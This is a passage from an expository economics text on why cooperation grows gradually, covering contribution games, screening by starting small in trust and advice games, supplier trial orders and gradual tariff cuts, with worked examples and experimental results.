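Marx and Matthews had already constructed an equilibrium of this kind and shown that it is approximately efficient when players discount the future very little. Lockwood and Thomas add that it is the best symmetric equilibrium at every discount factor above the critical one.

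With a known deadline and no bonus, cooperation unravels from the last payment backwards. A completion bonus b can prevent this. A player who can complete the project by paying g gains b + λg, so he is willing to pay up to b/(1 − λ) even if nothing follows. Because the players can count on the last payment, the threat of withholding it can sustain the earlier payments.

*Giving Little by Little* (Duffy, Ochs and Vesterlund, 2007) gives an example with three players who have six chips each and a target of 12. Every chip contributed is worth half a chip to each player, and completion brings each a bonus of one chip. In a single round, nobody would contribute more than two chips to complete the project, so the three could raise at most six, and the only equilibrium is to give nothing. With four rounds, each player can give one chip per round and stop if the total ever falls short. A player who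 follows this plan ends with the equivalent of nine chips, compared with 8.5 for one who stops in the last round and seven for one who never gives. Instalments therefore let the players finish a project that they could not finish in a single round. Giving nothing is still an equilibrium, however, and the theory does not predict which equilibrium the players will reach.

### When a partner can stop and use what is there

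In the game of Marx and Matthews, a player who stops paying can't prevent the others from continuing. In other projects, and in most negotiations, either side can end the process. Compte and Jehiel (2004), in *Gradualism in Bargaining and Contribution Games*, show that this is a separate reason for gradualism. In the negotiations they consider, a concession by one side raises the other's outside option, which is the payoff the other would get if the talks ended. For example, an arbitrator who settled the dispute might start from the offers already on the table. Ending the talks is wasteful, but a side that has received a large enough concession may end them anyway. Each side therefore concedes only a little at a time.

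When parties contribute to a joint project, Compte and Jehiel interpret the outside option as using the money paid so far to carry out part of the project. For example, suppose two towns are building a cycle path that costs 100. Each unit spent on an unfinished path is worth 0.5 to each town, while the finished path is worth 55 to each. The towns take turns contributing, and neither loses anything from delay.

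If one town paid 60 at the start, the other could pay nothing and enjoy an unfinished path worth 30 to it. Since the finished path is worth 55 to it, the second town would pay at most 25 of the remaining 40. The first town would then have to pay at least 75 in total for a path worth 55 to it, so it does not pay 60 at the start.

The same comparison limits every payment. A town making the last payment, x, gets 55 − x by finishing and 0.5(100 − x) by stopping, so x can be at most 10. The limit on the payment before that is 20, and no earlier payment can exceed 20. The towns therefore need at least six payments to finish the path.

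The last payment can be at most 10, which is the completion bonus of 5 divided by 1 − 0.5, as in the game of Marx and Matthews. Without the bonus, nobody would make the last payment, and the project would never start. As Duffy and colleagues note, Compte and Jehiel's contribution game also needs a completion bonus for the same reason.

### Which outcomes players can reach

Douglas Gale (2001) asks more generally where contributions can end up when nobody can take them back. He calls such games *monotone games* and leaves out discounting, so players care only about the final outcome. As Matthews explains, Gale requires a path to the outcome on which no player can ever do better on her own than she would at the end. Contributions may still have to rise gradually, because one large payment could take the other player to a point she prefers to the final outcome, but without discounting the delay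 does not lower the players' payoffs.

Groups larger than two face a further restriction. Suppose three neighbours are paying for a park, and a park that costs X is worth 2√X to each of them. The best park for the three together costs 9 and is worth 6 to each. If two of them pay 4.5 each and the third pays nothing, each payer gains 1.5. Either payer could gain at most 1 alone, by building a park that costs 1, so each prefers this plan to building alone.

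The plan still fails. On any path to 4.5 each, there is a first period by the end of which both payers have given more than 2. At least one of them enters that period having given 2 or less. If he brings his total to 2 and stops there, the park has a size of at least 4, which is worth at least 4 to him. After subtracting his payments, he ends with at least 2, more than the 1.5 he would get under the plan.

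The two payers are giving too much as a pair, because together they would prefer a park of size 4. In cooperative game theory, this puts the outcome outside the *core*, which is the set of outcomes where no group of players could make all its members better off using only its own contributions. In the example, an outcome is in the core only if the three neighbours pay 9 in total and each pays between 1 and 5. In the 2013 published version of his paper, Matthews proves that players can't even approximately reach an efficient outcome outside the core. This holds with or without discounting, and whatever order the players move in.

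Lockwood and Thomas showed that players with smooth payoffs always stop short of efficiency when they discount the future. Matthews also extends this result to any number of players, identical or not, and to every equilibrium. But if each player's payoff is smooth and has the structure of a prisoners' dilemma, sufficiently patient players can get as close as they like to any outcome in the core.

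Even slight discounting can greatly change how partners can divide the cost of a bridge that is worthless until finished. If the two partners who value the bridge at 90 and 100 did not discount, they could reach any division in which neither pays more than the bridge is worth to them. With a discount factor just below 1, they can reach only the division in which the first pays 50 and the second pays 100.

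In Matthews's result for smooth payoffs, the same path of contributions works for every sufficiently high discount factor, so the number of periods it takes to get close to the final outcome does not grow as the periods become shorter. If donors can respond to each other daily instead of yearly, they can be almost finished within days. Incentives require them to pay in steps, but not slowly, so a fund drive that lasts two years with a public running total probably needs some other explanation as well.

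### Giving in the laboratory

Duffy and colleagues tested whether instalments raise contributions, and whether they do so for the reasons the theory gives. Their subjects played the game with 12 chips described above, in groups of three, with each chip worth 10 cents. Some had one round in which to contribute and others had four, with the group's total announced after each. Only half of the sessions offered the bonus of one chip per player for completing the project. The 240 subjects each played 15 games, with new partners each time, which produced 300 group results per treatment.

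| | One round | Four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average chips per group, with bonus | 3.02 | 6.51 |
| Average chips per group, without bonus | 2.65 | 5.16 |
| Last five games, with bonus | 1.83 | 4.97 |
| Last five games, without bonus | 1.29 | 3.25 |
| Groups that reached 12 chips, with bonus | 0 of 300 | 38 of 300 |
| Groups that reached 12 chips, without bonus | 1 of 300 | 18 of 300 |

Having several rounds roughly doubled contributions. Subjects gave less as they gained experience, but contributions stayed higher with four rounds until the end. Even so, most groups fell well short of the target.

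Marx and Matthews's theory does not explain the increase, because it predicts that extra rounds will help only if there is a bonus, and contributions rose by a similar proportion without one. The bonus may still have helped somewhat, as groups that could earn it reached the target about twice as often.

Schelling's idea that each side can test the other's good faith by risking a little seems to fit better, but only some of the evidence supports it. In the four-round games with a bonus, subjects contributed 38 per cent of the time if someone else in their group had given in the previous round, and 14 per cent if nobody else had. Duffy and colleagues also ran a four-round treatment with no bonus in which subjects were not told what the others had given, so they could not test anybody's good faith. They still gave more than subjects with a single round, and about as much as those who saw the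 totals.

This is strong evidence that something other than conditional cooperation was at work. Perhaps people who have four chances to give feel that they should use more than one, or find four small gifts easier than one large one. In *Time-Based and Milestone-Based Feedback*, Erkal, Koh and Lam (2022) registered a related experiment on whether real-time feedback or intermediate goals do more to shape contributions over time.

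Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey (2016, *The Dynamic Free Rider Problem*) tested the effect of making contributions irreversible. In each period, subjects in groups of three or five divided their income between private consumption and a lasting public good that benefited the whole group in every period. Only some groups could later turn part of the public good back into private consumption.

Two theories make opposite predictions about whether groups build more when players can withdraw from the public good. In the best subgame-perfect equilibrium, players who can withdraw do better, as in the model of Lockwood and Thomas. In a *Markov equilibrium*, players look only at how much of the public good exists and ignore who did what. They invest too little because each expects the others to invest less as the stock grows. Being able to withdraw makes this worse, since others may consume what a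 player has just added.

The results favoured the Markov prediction. Groups that could not withdraw accumulated significantly more than groups that could, although both built too slowly and ended with too little. Groups that could withdraw invested heavily at first and then took some of it back until the stock was close to the Markov level, whereas the theory predicts a slow build-up to a steady level. In groups that could not withdraw, investment fell over time but remained positive, and the stock ended significantly above the Markov level.

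Battaglini and colleagues also ran a single-period version of the reversible game, in which they paid subjects directly for what the public good would have been worth in the future. Subjects could not promise or threaten anything because there were no later periods. For many sizes of the existing stock, contributions were no different from those in the full game, which suggests that promises and threats played little part there.

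But this experiment is not a clean test of the models of Marx and Matthews or Lockwood and Thomas. In their games, a selfish player who ignores the past never contributes, so any cooperation depends on promises about the future. In the experiment, the first units of the public good were so valuable that a player might gain by providing them himself. Groups could therefore provide some of the good without any conditional strategy, and irreversibility preserved it. Lee and colleagues found the opposite effect in early periods, so the effect of irreversibility seems to depend on the game.

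## Raising the stakes to expose an untrustworthy partner

In the models of Lockwood and Thomas and of Marx and Matthews, players know each other's motives and cooperate gradually because they can't take back what they have given. People who are unsure of a partner's motives have another reason to start small, even if they can stop cooperating at any time. An employer who doesn't know whether her new bookkeeper is honest can begin by putting him in charge of the petty cash. If he steals it, she learns that he is dishonest while losing only a small amount.

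Economists call this *screening*. The summary of an early Joel Watson research project, reposted on the grants website Grantome, gives arms-reduction treaties as an example, since countries rarely make a huge agreement quickly.

A dishonest bookkeeper who expects to run the whole payroll next month will leave the petty cash alone until then. Low stakes limit the damage he can do, but they expose him only if he doesn't expect a much better chance to steal soon.

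### The trust game

In *Starting small in project choice*, Hua and Watson (2022) study this problem in a game between a principal, such as an employer, and an agent who works for her. (Joel Sobel had described a similar game about loans in 1985.) In each period the principal chooses the stakes α, a number between 0 and 1. The agent sees her choice and either cooperates or betrays her. If he cooperates, each gets αΔ, where Δ is the length of a period, and the game continues. If he betrays her, he gets αx, she loses αc, and the game ends. Only the agent knows x, his gain from betrayal at full stakes.

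If the stakes never change, cooperating forever is worth αΔ/(1 − δ) to the agent, by the same sum as in the plain repeated game, and betrayal is worth αx. So he cooperates if x is at most Δ/(1 − δ), whatever the stakes. Hua and Watson call such an agent a good type and one with a larger x a bad type. With Δ = 1 and δ = 0.9, the cutoff is 10. A good type needn't be more honest than a bad one, because the two differ only in how much they could gain from betrayal.

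If the principal knew the agent was good, full stakes from the first period would be best for both of them, whereas she would never trust an agent she knew was bad. Rising stakes can persuade a bad agent to delay betraying her, but they can't rise above 1, and near the top of any path the remaining increases are too small to make waiting worthwhile. The principal can therefore influence when a bad agent betrays her but can't prevent it.

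### How fast the stakes can rise

Suppose a bad agent has x = 20, and the principal sets the stakes at 0.1 for one period and then raises them to 1. If he betrays her immediately, he gets 2. If he cooperates once and betrays her in the second period, he gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 20, or 18.1. So he waits, and she learns nothing from his good conduct in the first period.

To expose him early, she has to make waiting unattractive. An agent who betrays her in period k gets αₖx, and one who waits a single period longer gets αₖΔ + δαₖ₊₁x. He is willing to betray her now only if

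αₖ₊₁/αₖ ≤ (x − Δ)/(δx).

With x = 20, the right side is 19/18, so the stakes can rise by at most about 5.6 per cent per period. At that rate, they take 43 periods to rise from a tenth of their full level to the full level. The table gives the limit for other bad types, still with Δ = 1 and δ = 0.9.

| Gain from betrayal, x | Fastest rise per period | Periods from a tenth to full stakes |
|---|---|---|
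| 11 | 1.0% | 230 |
| 20 | 5.6% | 43 |
| 50 | 8.9% | 28 |
| 100 | 10.0% | 25 |

The agents who gain least from betraying the principal are the hardest to expose. Waiting one more period brings every agent the same αₖΔ, but an agent with more to gain from betrayal loses more by delaying it. In Hua and Watson's terms, agents with a high x are in effect less patient, and in every equilibrium with some trust they betray the principal no later than those with a lower x.

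However large x is, the limit stays below 1/δ, which here means a rise of about 11 per cent. The stakes can rise faster when agents are less patient. With δ = 0.8, they can rise by almost 19 per cent per period and still expose the agent with x = 20. With δ = 0.95, the same agent isn't a bad type, because the dividing line rises to 20.

### Trusting someone who is probably bad

Screening also keeps good agents at low stakes for a long time, so it may not be worthwhile for the principal if good agents are rare. Suppose that she loses c = 20 if betrayed at full stakes, all bad agents have x = 20, and a share q of agents are good. If she starts at full stakes, she gains 10 from a good agent and loses 20 to a bad one, so this is worthwhile only if more than two thirds of agents are good.

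Starting small and exposing every bad agent in the first period helps the principal, but she still expects to lose unless at least half of agents are good. If the opening level is α₁, a bad agent gets 20α₁ by betraying her at once. He could instead cooperate forever and collect the same payments as a good agent, so he betrays her at once only if those payments are worth no more than 20α₁. The principal receives the same payments as the agent while they cooperate, so she gains at most 20α₁ from a good agent, and she loses 20α₁ to a bad one.

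If good agents are rarer than that, the betrayals have to be spread out. When the stakes rise at exactly 5.6 per cent per period, it makes no difference to a bad agent when he betrays the principal, so different bad agents can do so at different times. If the chance of betrayal in each period is 1 in 21, the principal breaks even, because she gains α with probability 20/21 and loses 20α with probability 1/21. Each period without a betrayal also makes her more confident that the agent is good. If only one agent in ten is good, 48 periods are enough to expose all the bad ones. For the stakes to reach their full level just after those 48 periods, they have to start at about 7.5 per cent of it.

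The same method works for any share of good agents above zero, but when the share is smaller, the stakes start lower and take longer to rise. Hua and Watson prove that an equilibrium with some trust exists for any distribution of types. They note that this depends on the principal being able to start small. If she could choose only between full stakes and none, she would choose none whenever good agents were rare enough.

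### Two uncertain partners and a binding plan

Watson had already studied long partnerships in which each partner is either a good or a bad type and neither is sure which the other is. The partners jointly determine how the stakes change over time, and at every moment each decides whether to keep cooperating. Here too, good partners can reach lasting cooperation, however pessimistic they are about each other at first.

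*Starting Small and Commitment* examines the efficient equilibria of this game, those that no other equilibrium improves on for every type of both partners. In these equilibria, the partners generally start small, and bad types quickly reveal themselves. Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, adds a strong condition to rule out plans that the partners would later want to change. The partners also start small in the only equilibrium that meets this condition, but bad types do not reveal themselves quickly.

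Exposing bad types quickly requires a plan that the partners can't change. Suppose that all the bad types are expected to betray their partners at the start. Two partners who get through that stage know they can trust each other, so both would gain by going to full stakes at once. But a bad type who expected this would behave well at the start and cheat just after the jump. To prevent this, the stakes have to keep rising slowly even when there is nobody left to expose, and without a binding agreement the partners have no reason to follow such a slow schedule.

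When both sides may be bad, a bad type who delays betrayal probably also risks his partner betraying him first. This makes early betrayal more attractive than in the trust game, where only the agent can betray.

Hua and Watson illustrate the problem of renegotiation with a version of the trust game in which about 38 per cent of agents are good and the bad agents' gains lie between 11.5 and 30. In one equilibrium, all the bad agents betray the principal in the first period, but the stakes don't reach their full level until period 30. If the agent hasn't betrayed her by period 2, she knows he is good and would like to raise the stakes to their full level immediately instead of waiting another 28 periods.

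In another equilibrium, nobody betrays her until period 30, when the stakes reach their maximum and all the bad agents betray her at once. By then, she would rather go back to the stakes of period 29, at which everyone cooperates. So if she can revise the plan, the bad agents can't all reveal themselves at the start or all wait until the end.

### Putting the choice of stakes inside the game

A weakness of Watson's two-sided model is that the path of the stakes comes from outside the game. Watson interprets it as the partners' joint decision, but no player makes a move that sets the stakes, so the model doesn't show that the partners would choose this path. His test for renegotiation has the same problem, because the changes he considers aren't equilibria of the game he analyses.

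Hua and Watson respond by letting the principal choose the stakes in every period, and they define exactly how she may change the original plan. In any period, she can set new stakes for that period and then continue as though from a different point in the plan. For example, she can stall by repeating the previous period's stakes, which delays the plan by one period. She can also change only the current stakes, or jump ahead by any number of periods.

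The agent's incentives restrict these changes. If the principal jumps to a point where she would believe that every agent with x above 15 has gone, she must set stakes that lead exactly those agents to betray her now. Hua and Watson call an equilibrium *alteration-proof* if it involves some trust and no permitted change would increase the principal's expected payoff. Every permitted change produces an equilibrium of the rest of the game, which was not true in the earlier model.

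Three properties follow. Good agents never betray the principal, and she goes to full stakes as soon as all the bad agents have gone. Until then, the stakes rise at exactly the limit

αₖ₊₁/αₖ = (xₖ − Δ)/(δxₖ),

where xₖ is the dividing line between agents who betray her in period k and those who stay. If the stakes were due to rise faster than this after a period in which nobody betrays her, she could set that period's stakes a little higher without affecting anyone's conduct, and she would gain by doing so. Since the agents with the largest gains leave first, xₖ falls over time, and the rise becomes slower in percentage terms as trust grows.

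This reply is only partial. The game has uncertainty on only one side, so it doesn't provide the same foundation for the two-sided model. It also assumes that only the principal can impose a new plan. Hua and Watson say that if the agent could do so instead, the stakes would start higher and the principal would expect to gain nothing until all the bad agents had gone.

In another equilibrium, the principal always sets the stakes at zero because she expects every agent to betray her. Alteration-proofness doesn't apply to this equilibrium, since it involves no trust. Hua and Watson argue that players who could discuss their plans would abandon it, because both would gain from switching to a plan with some trust.

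### When the principal can adjust the stakes at any moment

The trust game can have several alteration-proof equilibria for a given period length. Hua and Watson's main result is that all of these equilibria approach the same path as the periods become very short. Let r be the discount rate, so that cooperating forever at stakes α is worth α/r. An agent is now bad if x is greater than 1/r.

When periods are very short, the principal's expected payoff along this path is α/r at every moment, which is the value of cooperating forever at the current stakes. She could get this much by stalling repeatedly, so she would stall if the plan gave her less. If it gave her more, the short periods would make her want to jump ahead.

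Two equations now determine the path. The first is the limit on the rise, which becomes

α′/α = r − 1/x,

where α′ is the speed at which the stakes rise and x is the gain of the agent who is about to betray her.

The second equation balances the principal's gains and losses. Let h be the rate at which the remaining agents betray her. Rising stakes increase the value of the relationship by α′/r per unit of time, while betrayals cost her h(α/r + αc), because she loses both the relationship and αc. The payments from cooperation are just enough to cover her discounting, so the other two terms must cancel, which gives

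α′/α = (1 + rc)h.

These equations have a simple consequence. Let p be the principal's current estimate of the probability that the agent is good. As long as nobody betrays her, p grows at the rate h. The stakes grow 1 + rc times as fast, and both reach 1 when the last bad agent leaves. Therefore

α = p^(1 + rc).

The stakes depend only on her current confidence, her discount rate and the harm a betrayal does. If betrayal does her no harm (c = 0), the stakes equal p. Even then she starts small, because bad agents cooperate while they wait and she doesn't want to lose them all at once.

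The distribution of bad types does affect how long the climb takes. Hua and Watson solve the case in which c = 1 and every gain between a lowest value L and a highest value H is equally likely among bad agents. If a share q of all agents are good, the stakes start at q^(1 + r). By the time the dividing line has fallen to x, the principal's confidence is

p = q/[q + (1 − q)(x − L)/(H − L)],

and the stakes are p^(1 + r). The table uses their examples, with r = 0.1 and L just above the dividing line of 10.

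| Share of good agents | Highest gain from betrayal | Stakes at the start | Time to full stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 30 | 0.30 | 83 |
| One fifth | 30 | 0.17 | 149 |
| One third | 60 | 0.30 | 44 |

When good agents are rarer, the stakes start lower and take longer to reach their maximum. Doubling the highest gain doesn't change the starting stakes, but it almost halves the time to reach the maximum, because agents with more to gain are less willing to wait. (Hua and Watson's commentary describes the opposite effect, but their formula and proof both imply a shorter time.) The stakes rise faster, but betrayals also come faster, so the principal's expected payoff at the start is still α/r.

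In the first row, the principal spends most of the time screening out agents who are barely bad. The stakes rise from 0.30 to 0.82 in the first 25 units of time, by which point the only bad agents left are those with gains below 12. The remaining 0.18 takes another 58 units. If the lowest gain among bad agents were 12, the whole increase would take only 31 units. When there is no gap between good and bad types, the principal never finishes screening.

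A more harmful betrayal calls for more caution. If c were 20 instead of 1 in the first row, the stakes would start below 4 per cent of their full level and take about 227 units of time to reach that level.

The stakes rise gradually even though the principal can change them as often as she likes and is always tempted to raise them faster. A monopolist selling a durable good is similarly tempted to cut his price to reach more buyers sooner, and when he can change it very often, he ends up charging a low price from the start. Hua and Watson give two reasons why the principal acts differently. A monopolist still profits from a low price, but a principal who raises the stakes too soon loses money to bad agents. She also earns something from good agents while the stakes are low, whereas a monopolist charging a high price earns nothing from buyers who are waiting for a lower one.

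### How well the speed fits real relationships

The first equation implies that the stakes cannot grow faster than the discount rate. If partners discount the future by 10 per cent a year, the increase in the first row of the table takes 83 years. Many business relationships grow much faster. The model can fit them only if bad partners discount the future heavily, perhaps because they expect the relationship to end soon for some other reason.

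Hua and Watson see support for their theory in venture capital. Investors usually fund a new company in stages, and its founder could spend the money on private benefits. The theory predicts that when investors find it harder to judge the founder, they invest less at first and the company takes longer to go public. Hua and Watson cite studies by Paul Gompers and Xuan Tian as consistent with this. But investors might also fund a company in stages because nobody, including the founder, knows whether it will succeed. Hua and Watson mention earlier work by James Rauch and Watson in which partners with no private information sometimes start small for this reason.

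Hua's *Essays on Reputation Dynamics in Agency Relationships* (2024) tests a related lending model on loans backed by the US Small Business Administration. Repeat borrowers default less often, as expected if lenders had screened out the worst risks. They pay lower interest rates at first but higher ones when they refinance. But first-time borrowers get larger loans than repeat borrowers, which doesn't fit easily with the simple idea that lenders start small and lend more as trust grows. In a laboratory experiment by Melis Kartal, Wieland Müller and James Tremewan, however, subjects did build trust by starting small when they had the option.

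### Advice to a listener who may be biased

A partner can also betray trust by misusing information. A manufacturer may know more about demand than a shop does and advise it on prices, but the shop may prefer a higher price than the manufacturer does. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) studies a game of this kind with a fixed number of periods and no discounting.

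In each period a sender learns whether the state is 0 or 1, which are equally likely, and sends a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision. The sender can lie. He wants the decision to equal the state, and his loss is the period's stakes times the squared difference between the two. An unbiased receiver wants the same decision, while a biased one wants a decision that is higher by b. Only the receiver knows which type she is.

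If b is greater than ½, the sender tells the truth only when he is confident enough that the receiver won't make the biased decision. In a single period, the probability that she will make it must be at most 1/(2b). Once he knows that she is biased, he stops giving her useful information.

A biased receiver therefore has to choose between getting her way now and receiving good advice later. If she acts as though she were unbiased, she loses b² times the current stakes. If she makes the decision she prefers, she will have to guess in the next period, which costs her a quarter of that period's stakes. The two costs are equal if

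next period's stakes = 4b² × current stakes.

Atakan and colleagues show that the stakes grow at this rate in the equilibrium that is best for both players, if the receiver's initial reputation is bad enough. With b = 0.6, the stakes rise by 44 per cent per period. With b = 1, they quadruple each period. In a ten-period relationship, the last period then accounts for three quarters of the total stakes and the first for about three millionths. If b is below ½, the stakes fall over time. These results hold whether the sender or the receiver chooses the stakes.

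As in the trust game, the stakes rise faster when the temptation is stronger. In the trust game, this is because an agent with more to gain is less willing to wait. Here, a more biased receiver gives up more by behaving well, so the players need to leave more of the stakes for later to give her enough reason to do so.

Atakan and colleagues also find that the sender doesn't want to expose a biased receiver early. He would rather give her accurate information than have her guess, and he can do that only while he is unsure whether she is biased. In their ten-period example, b is 1 and the receiver has a 90 per cent chance of being biased. In the sender's best equilibrium, a biased receiver avoids the biased decision for the first six periods and then takes it some of the time. If the sender has seen no biased decision by the last period, he thinks there is an even chance she is unbiased, which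 is just enough for him to tell the truth.

Cooperation doesn't unravel from the last period in this game, even though both players know when the game will end. The model assumes that an unbiased receiver always makes the decision that best fits what she believes about the state, so the sender has a reason to tell her the truth until the end. Both players would prefer to spread the same total stakes over more periods, provided the extra time doesn't lower their payoffs.

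## Relationships in which cheating becomes less attractive over time

A partner who would never cheat may still leave for something better. Two firms may keep their prices high together while each tries to invent a product that would let it take the whole market. Furusawa and Kawakami use this example to show that cooperation can grow even when players can reverse every step and no cheats are exposed. As long as neither firm leaves, each becomes more confident that the other will stay. This makes future cooperation worth more, so each has more to lose by cheating.

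Other changes can loosen the incentive constraint in the same way. A buyer may learn that a supplier is competent, or a tariff cut may shrink the industry that would gain from a trade war. People may also get used to cooperating.

### Growing confidence that a partner will stay

Furusawa and Kawakami start from the linear game, in which cheating on a level c gives βc instead of c. The maximum level is 1. Each player is either a stayer, who has no outside option, or a searcher, who receives an outside offer with probability q at the start of every period after the first. (Furusawa and Kawakami call these the low and high types.) The offer is worth at least as much as full cooperation forever, so a searcher always takes it, which ends the relationship.

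Players know only their own type. Let pₜ be the probability in period t that a player's partner is a stayer. Stayers always remain for another period, while searchers remain with probability 1 − q. If the partner is still there a period later, Bayes' rule gives

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ/[pₜ + (1 − pₜ)(1 − q)].

Suppose first that both types behave alike until an offer arrives, which makes this a pooling equilibrium. From period t, the chance that the partner will still be there s periods later is pₜ + (1 − pₜ)(1 − q)ˢ. A stayer therefore keeps to the plan if

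(β − 1)cₜ ≤ Σ δˢ[pₜ + (1 − pₜ)(1 − q)ˢ]cₜ₊ₛ,

where the sum runs over all later periods, s = 1, 2, 3 and so on. For a searcher, each term on the right is also multiplied by (1 − q)ˢ, because he may leave himself. His outside offers come whether or not he cheats, so they don't affect the comparison. He has less future cooperation to lose than a stayer does, and his constraint therefore sets the limit for both types. Even two stayers have to build cooperation slowly, since neither can prove that he is one.

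The table shows the best path when β = 2, δ = 0.8, q = 0.3 and each player starts with a 20 per cent chance of being a stayer.

| Period | Chance that the partner is a stayer | Level of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| 6 and later | 0.60 and rising | 1 |

Full cooperation becomes possible once the chance that the partner is a stayer reaches about 0.57. Furusawa and Kawakami work backwards from that point. In periods 1 to 4 of the example, the searcher's constraint holds with equality both in that period and in the next, which gives

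cₜ = [β/(β − 1)] × δ(1 − q)[pₜ + (1 − pₜ)(1 − q)] × cₜ₊₁.

In the first period, the coefficient on c₂ is 2 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.76, or about 0.85, so the players start at about 85 per cent of the second period's level.

A rising path didn't help in the plain game, where the players' patience never changed. Here a searcher's effective discount factor, which includes the chance that both players are still there next period, starts at about 0.43 and rises towards 0.56 as he becomes more sure of his partner. With β = 2, cooperation at a constant level needs a discount factor of 0.5, which the searcher lacks at first but reaches as the relationship continues.

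This happens only for intermediate values of q. If β and δ stay the same and q is below about 0.21, the players can cooperate fully from the start, because even two known searchers would stay together long enough. If q is above 0.375, a searcher is too likely to leave, even when he is certain that his partner will stay, and the pooling equilibrium has no cooperation. Between these values, a higher q speeds up learning, because a partner's continued presence is better evidence that he is a stayer. But it also lowers the level of cooperation the players can sustain for any given confidence that their partner is a stayer. With q = 0.35 instead of 0.3, they start at 0.31 and don't reach full cooperation until period 9.

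### One test instead of a slow climb

The players can also learn each other's types immediately. In a separating equilibrium, stayers choose a test level of cooperation in the first period and searchers choose zero. In the example with q = 0.4, two players cooperate fully from the second period on if both pass the test, and never cooperate otherwise.

The test level has to be between about 0.19 and 0.8. If it were higher, a stayer would lose too much to a partner who would probably turn out to be a searcher. If it were lower, a searcher would pass the test and then cheat in the second period, when cooperation is at its full level.

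This equilibrium is better than pooling when q = 0.4, because pooling allows no cooperation. Once both players have passed the test, only the stayer's constraint matters, and it is easier to satisfy. But if each player has a 20 per cent chance of being a stayer, both pass only 4 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent if that chance is 80 per cent.

When q = 0.3, one stayer is enough for the pair to cooperate fully from the second period, because a searcher who knows that his partner will stay is willing to cooperate until an offer comes. But both players fail the test 64 per cent of the time, and a stayer who meets a searcher loses his test contribution. Pooling gives both types a higher discounted payoff over the whole relationship. A stayer gets about 2.12, compared with at most 1.44 from testing, and a searcher gets 1.19, compared with at most 0.65. The searcher's figures exclude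 his outside offers, which are the same in both equilibria.

Furusawa and Kawakami prove that testing is more efficient when the temptation to cheat is large, and that pooling is more efficient when the temptation is small and few players are stayers. They expect people in small, settled circles, such as a workplace or an established industry, to build cooperation gradually, because temptation is low there and few people want to leave. But if few want to leave, partners can begin at or near full cooperation, so a long build-up seems unlikely in these circles.

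The theory also requires outside offers to be worth at least as much as lasting full cooperation. If they are worth less, players who could have built up cooperation gradually can instead cooperate fully from the start, and neither will want to leave.

### Trial orders from an unfamiliar supplier

A new partner may intend to stay and behave well but be unable to do the work. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) studies a firm in a rich country looking for a supplier in a poorer one. When the firm finds a candidate, it can look for someone else, place a small trial order, or place a large order, which requires an investment it can't recover. Neither side knows whether the large order would succeed. The supplier has no private information, so in the basic model the buyer faces investment under uncertainty, with no threat of cheating.

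Suppose that a successful large order is worth 100 to the buyer, who has to spend 40 before learning whether the supplier can fill it. Half of all suppliers can. Finding a supplier costs 10, a trial order costs 6 and the discount factor is 0.9. (To keep the arithmetic simple, let a trial order always settle the question. In Rauch and Watson's model it may reveal nothing, and the buyer can raise the chance of learning something by spending more on it.)

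With these numbers, starting a new search is worth 20 to the buyer, or 18 if it has to wait a period. Its three choices are then worth:

- large order: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 18 − 40 = 19
- trial order: 0.5 × 0.9 × (100 − 40) + 0.5 × 18 − 6 = 30
- another search: 18

The trial order delays the profit by a period but saves the buyer from wasting 40 on a supplier who can't deliver. This protection is worth more when the large order is riskier. Suppose only 40 per cent of suppliers like this one could fill the order, the investment is 50, and success is worth 145.5. An immediate large order is still worth 19, but a trial is now worth about 39.

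A buyer also has more reason to place a trial order when finding a supplier is expensive. Suppose the buyer finds an unusually weak candidate, with only a 20 per cent chance of success. A trial is worth 19.2, slightly more than the 18 from looking elsewhere. If finding a supplier cost 5 instead of 10, looking elsewhere would be worth about 26.2 and a trial only 25.7, so the buyer would reject the candidate without testing it. Rauch and Watson call the environment "unfamiliar", and not just uncertain, because a buyer that could easily find another supplier would not bother to test a doubtful one.

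In an extension of the model, the supplier can shirk on the large order, but he loses the relationship if he does. New buyers also start small with risky suppliers, so he would then face another slow start. This gives him more to lose by shirking, so his current buyer needs to monitor him less.

Their evidence is a 1992 survey by Egan and Mody of American firms that bought from poorer countries. The buyers often began with small orders, perhaps for a simple product, and let the relationship grow. One buyer said, "I do not invest in plant X but in Mr. Y." Many cared more about how well a factory was managed than about its machines, which they thought they could easily replace. They also preferred suppliers they knew, and commonly took on new ones only when their current suppliers couldn't keep up with sales or meet new requirements.

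The survey fits the idea that buyers use small orders to learn about a supplier's ability. But the buyers also wanted suppliers who would "do what they say they will do", which is partly a matter of honesty, so small orders could also screen out cheats. The survey doesn't show whether buyers start small more often when search is expensive or projects are risky, as the model predicts. Data would also be needed to test another prediction, that among suppliers with whom an immediate large order is worth the same, successful partnerships that began with a trial should last at least as long as those that didn't. The model predicts this because buyers use trials for riskier projects, which are more profitable when they succeed and so give the buyer less reason to switch, not because the trial itself strengthens the partnership.

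### Tariff cuts that make the next cut possible

A large country can gain from a tariff at its partners' expense, because the tariff reduces its imports, which lowers the price that foreign sellers receive. When every country does this, they all lose, so the situation is a prisoners' dilemma. No world government enforces trade agreements, so they last only if each country finds it worthwhile to keep its promises.

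In *A Theory of Gradual Trade Liberalization*, Staiger considers workers whose skills are useful only in an industry that competes with imports. A high tariff wastes resources by encouraging a country to make goods it could buy more cheaply abroad. But while these workers keep their skills, part of what the country would have wasted becomes extra income for them. This makes breaking an agreement more attractive and the tariff war that follows less painful.

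Very patient countries can go straight to free trade. Somewhat less patient countries can cut tariffs only partway at first. This cut leads some workers to leave the protected industry. In each later period, there is a fixed chance that these workers lose their old skills. Once they do, the incentive constraint loosens and the countries can agree on another cut, which moves more workers. The more workers there are to move, the more rounds the countries need.

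Staiger uses the model to examine the "bicycle" theory of trade talks, which holds that countries have to keep moving forward or they will fall off. Staiger shows that if governments suddenly lose the political will for any future round, they can't keep their current tariffs unless they have already reached free trade. At the current tariff, a country was only just willing to keep its promises, and it was willing partly because it expected further cuts. Without that expectation, the tariff has to rise until cheating is no longer worthwhile.

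Staiger describes two ways the process might slow down or reverse. If workers who move into export industries acquire specialised skills there that earn them extra income, the process could run in reverse in those industries and eventually halt liberalisation. Workers who remain in the protected industry might also organise to keep their colleagues from leaving, since each departure makes the next tariff cut easier.

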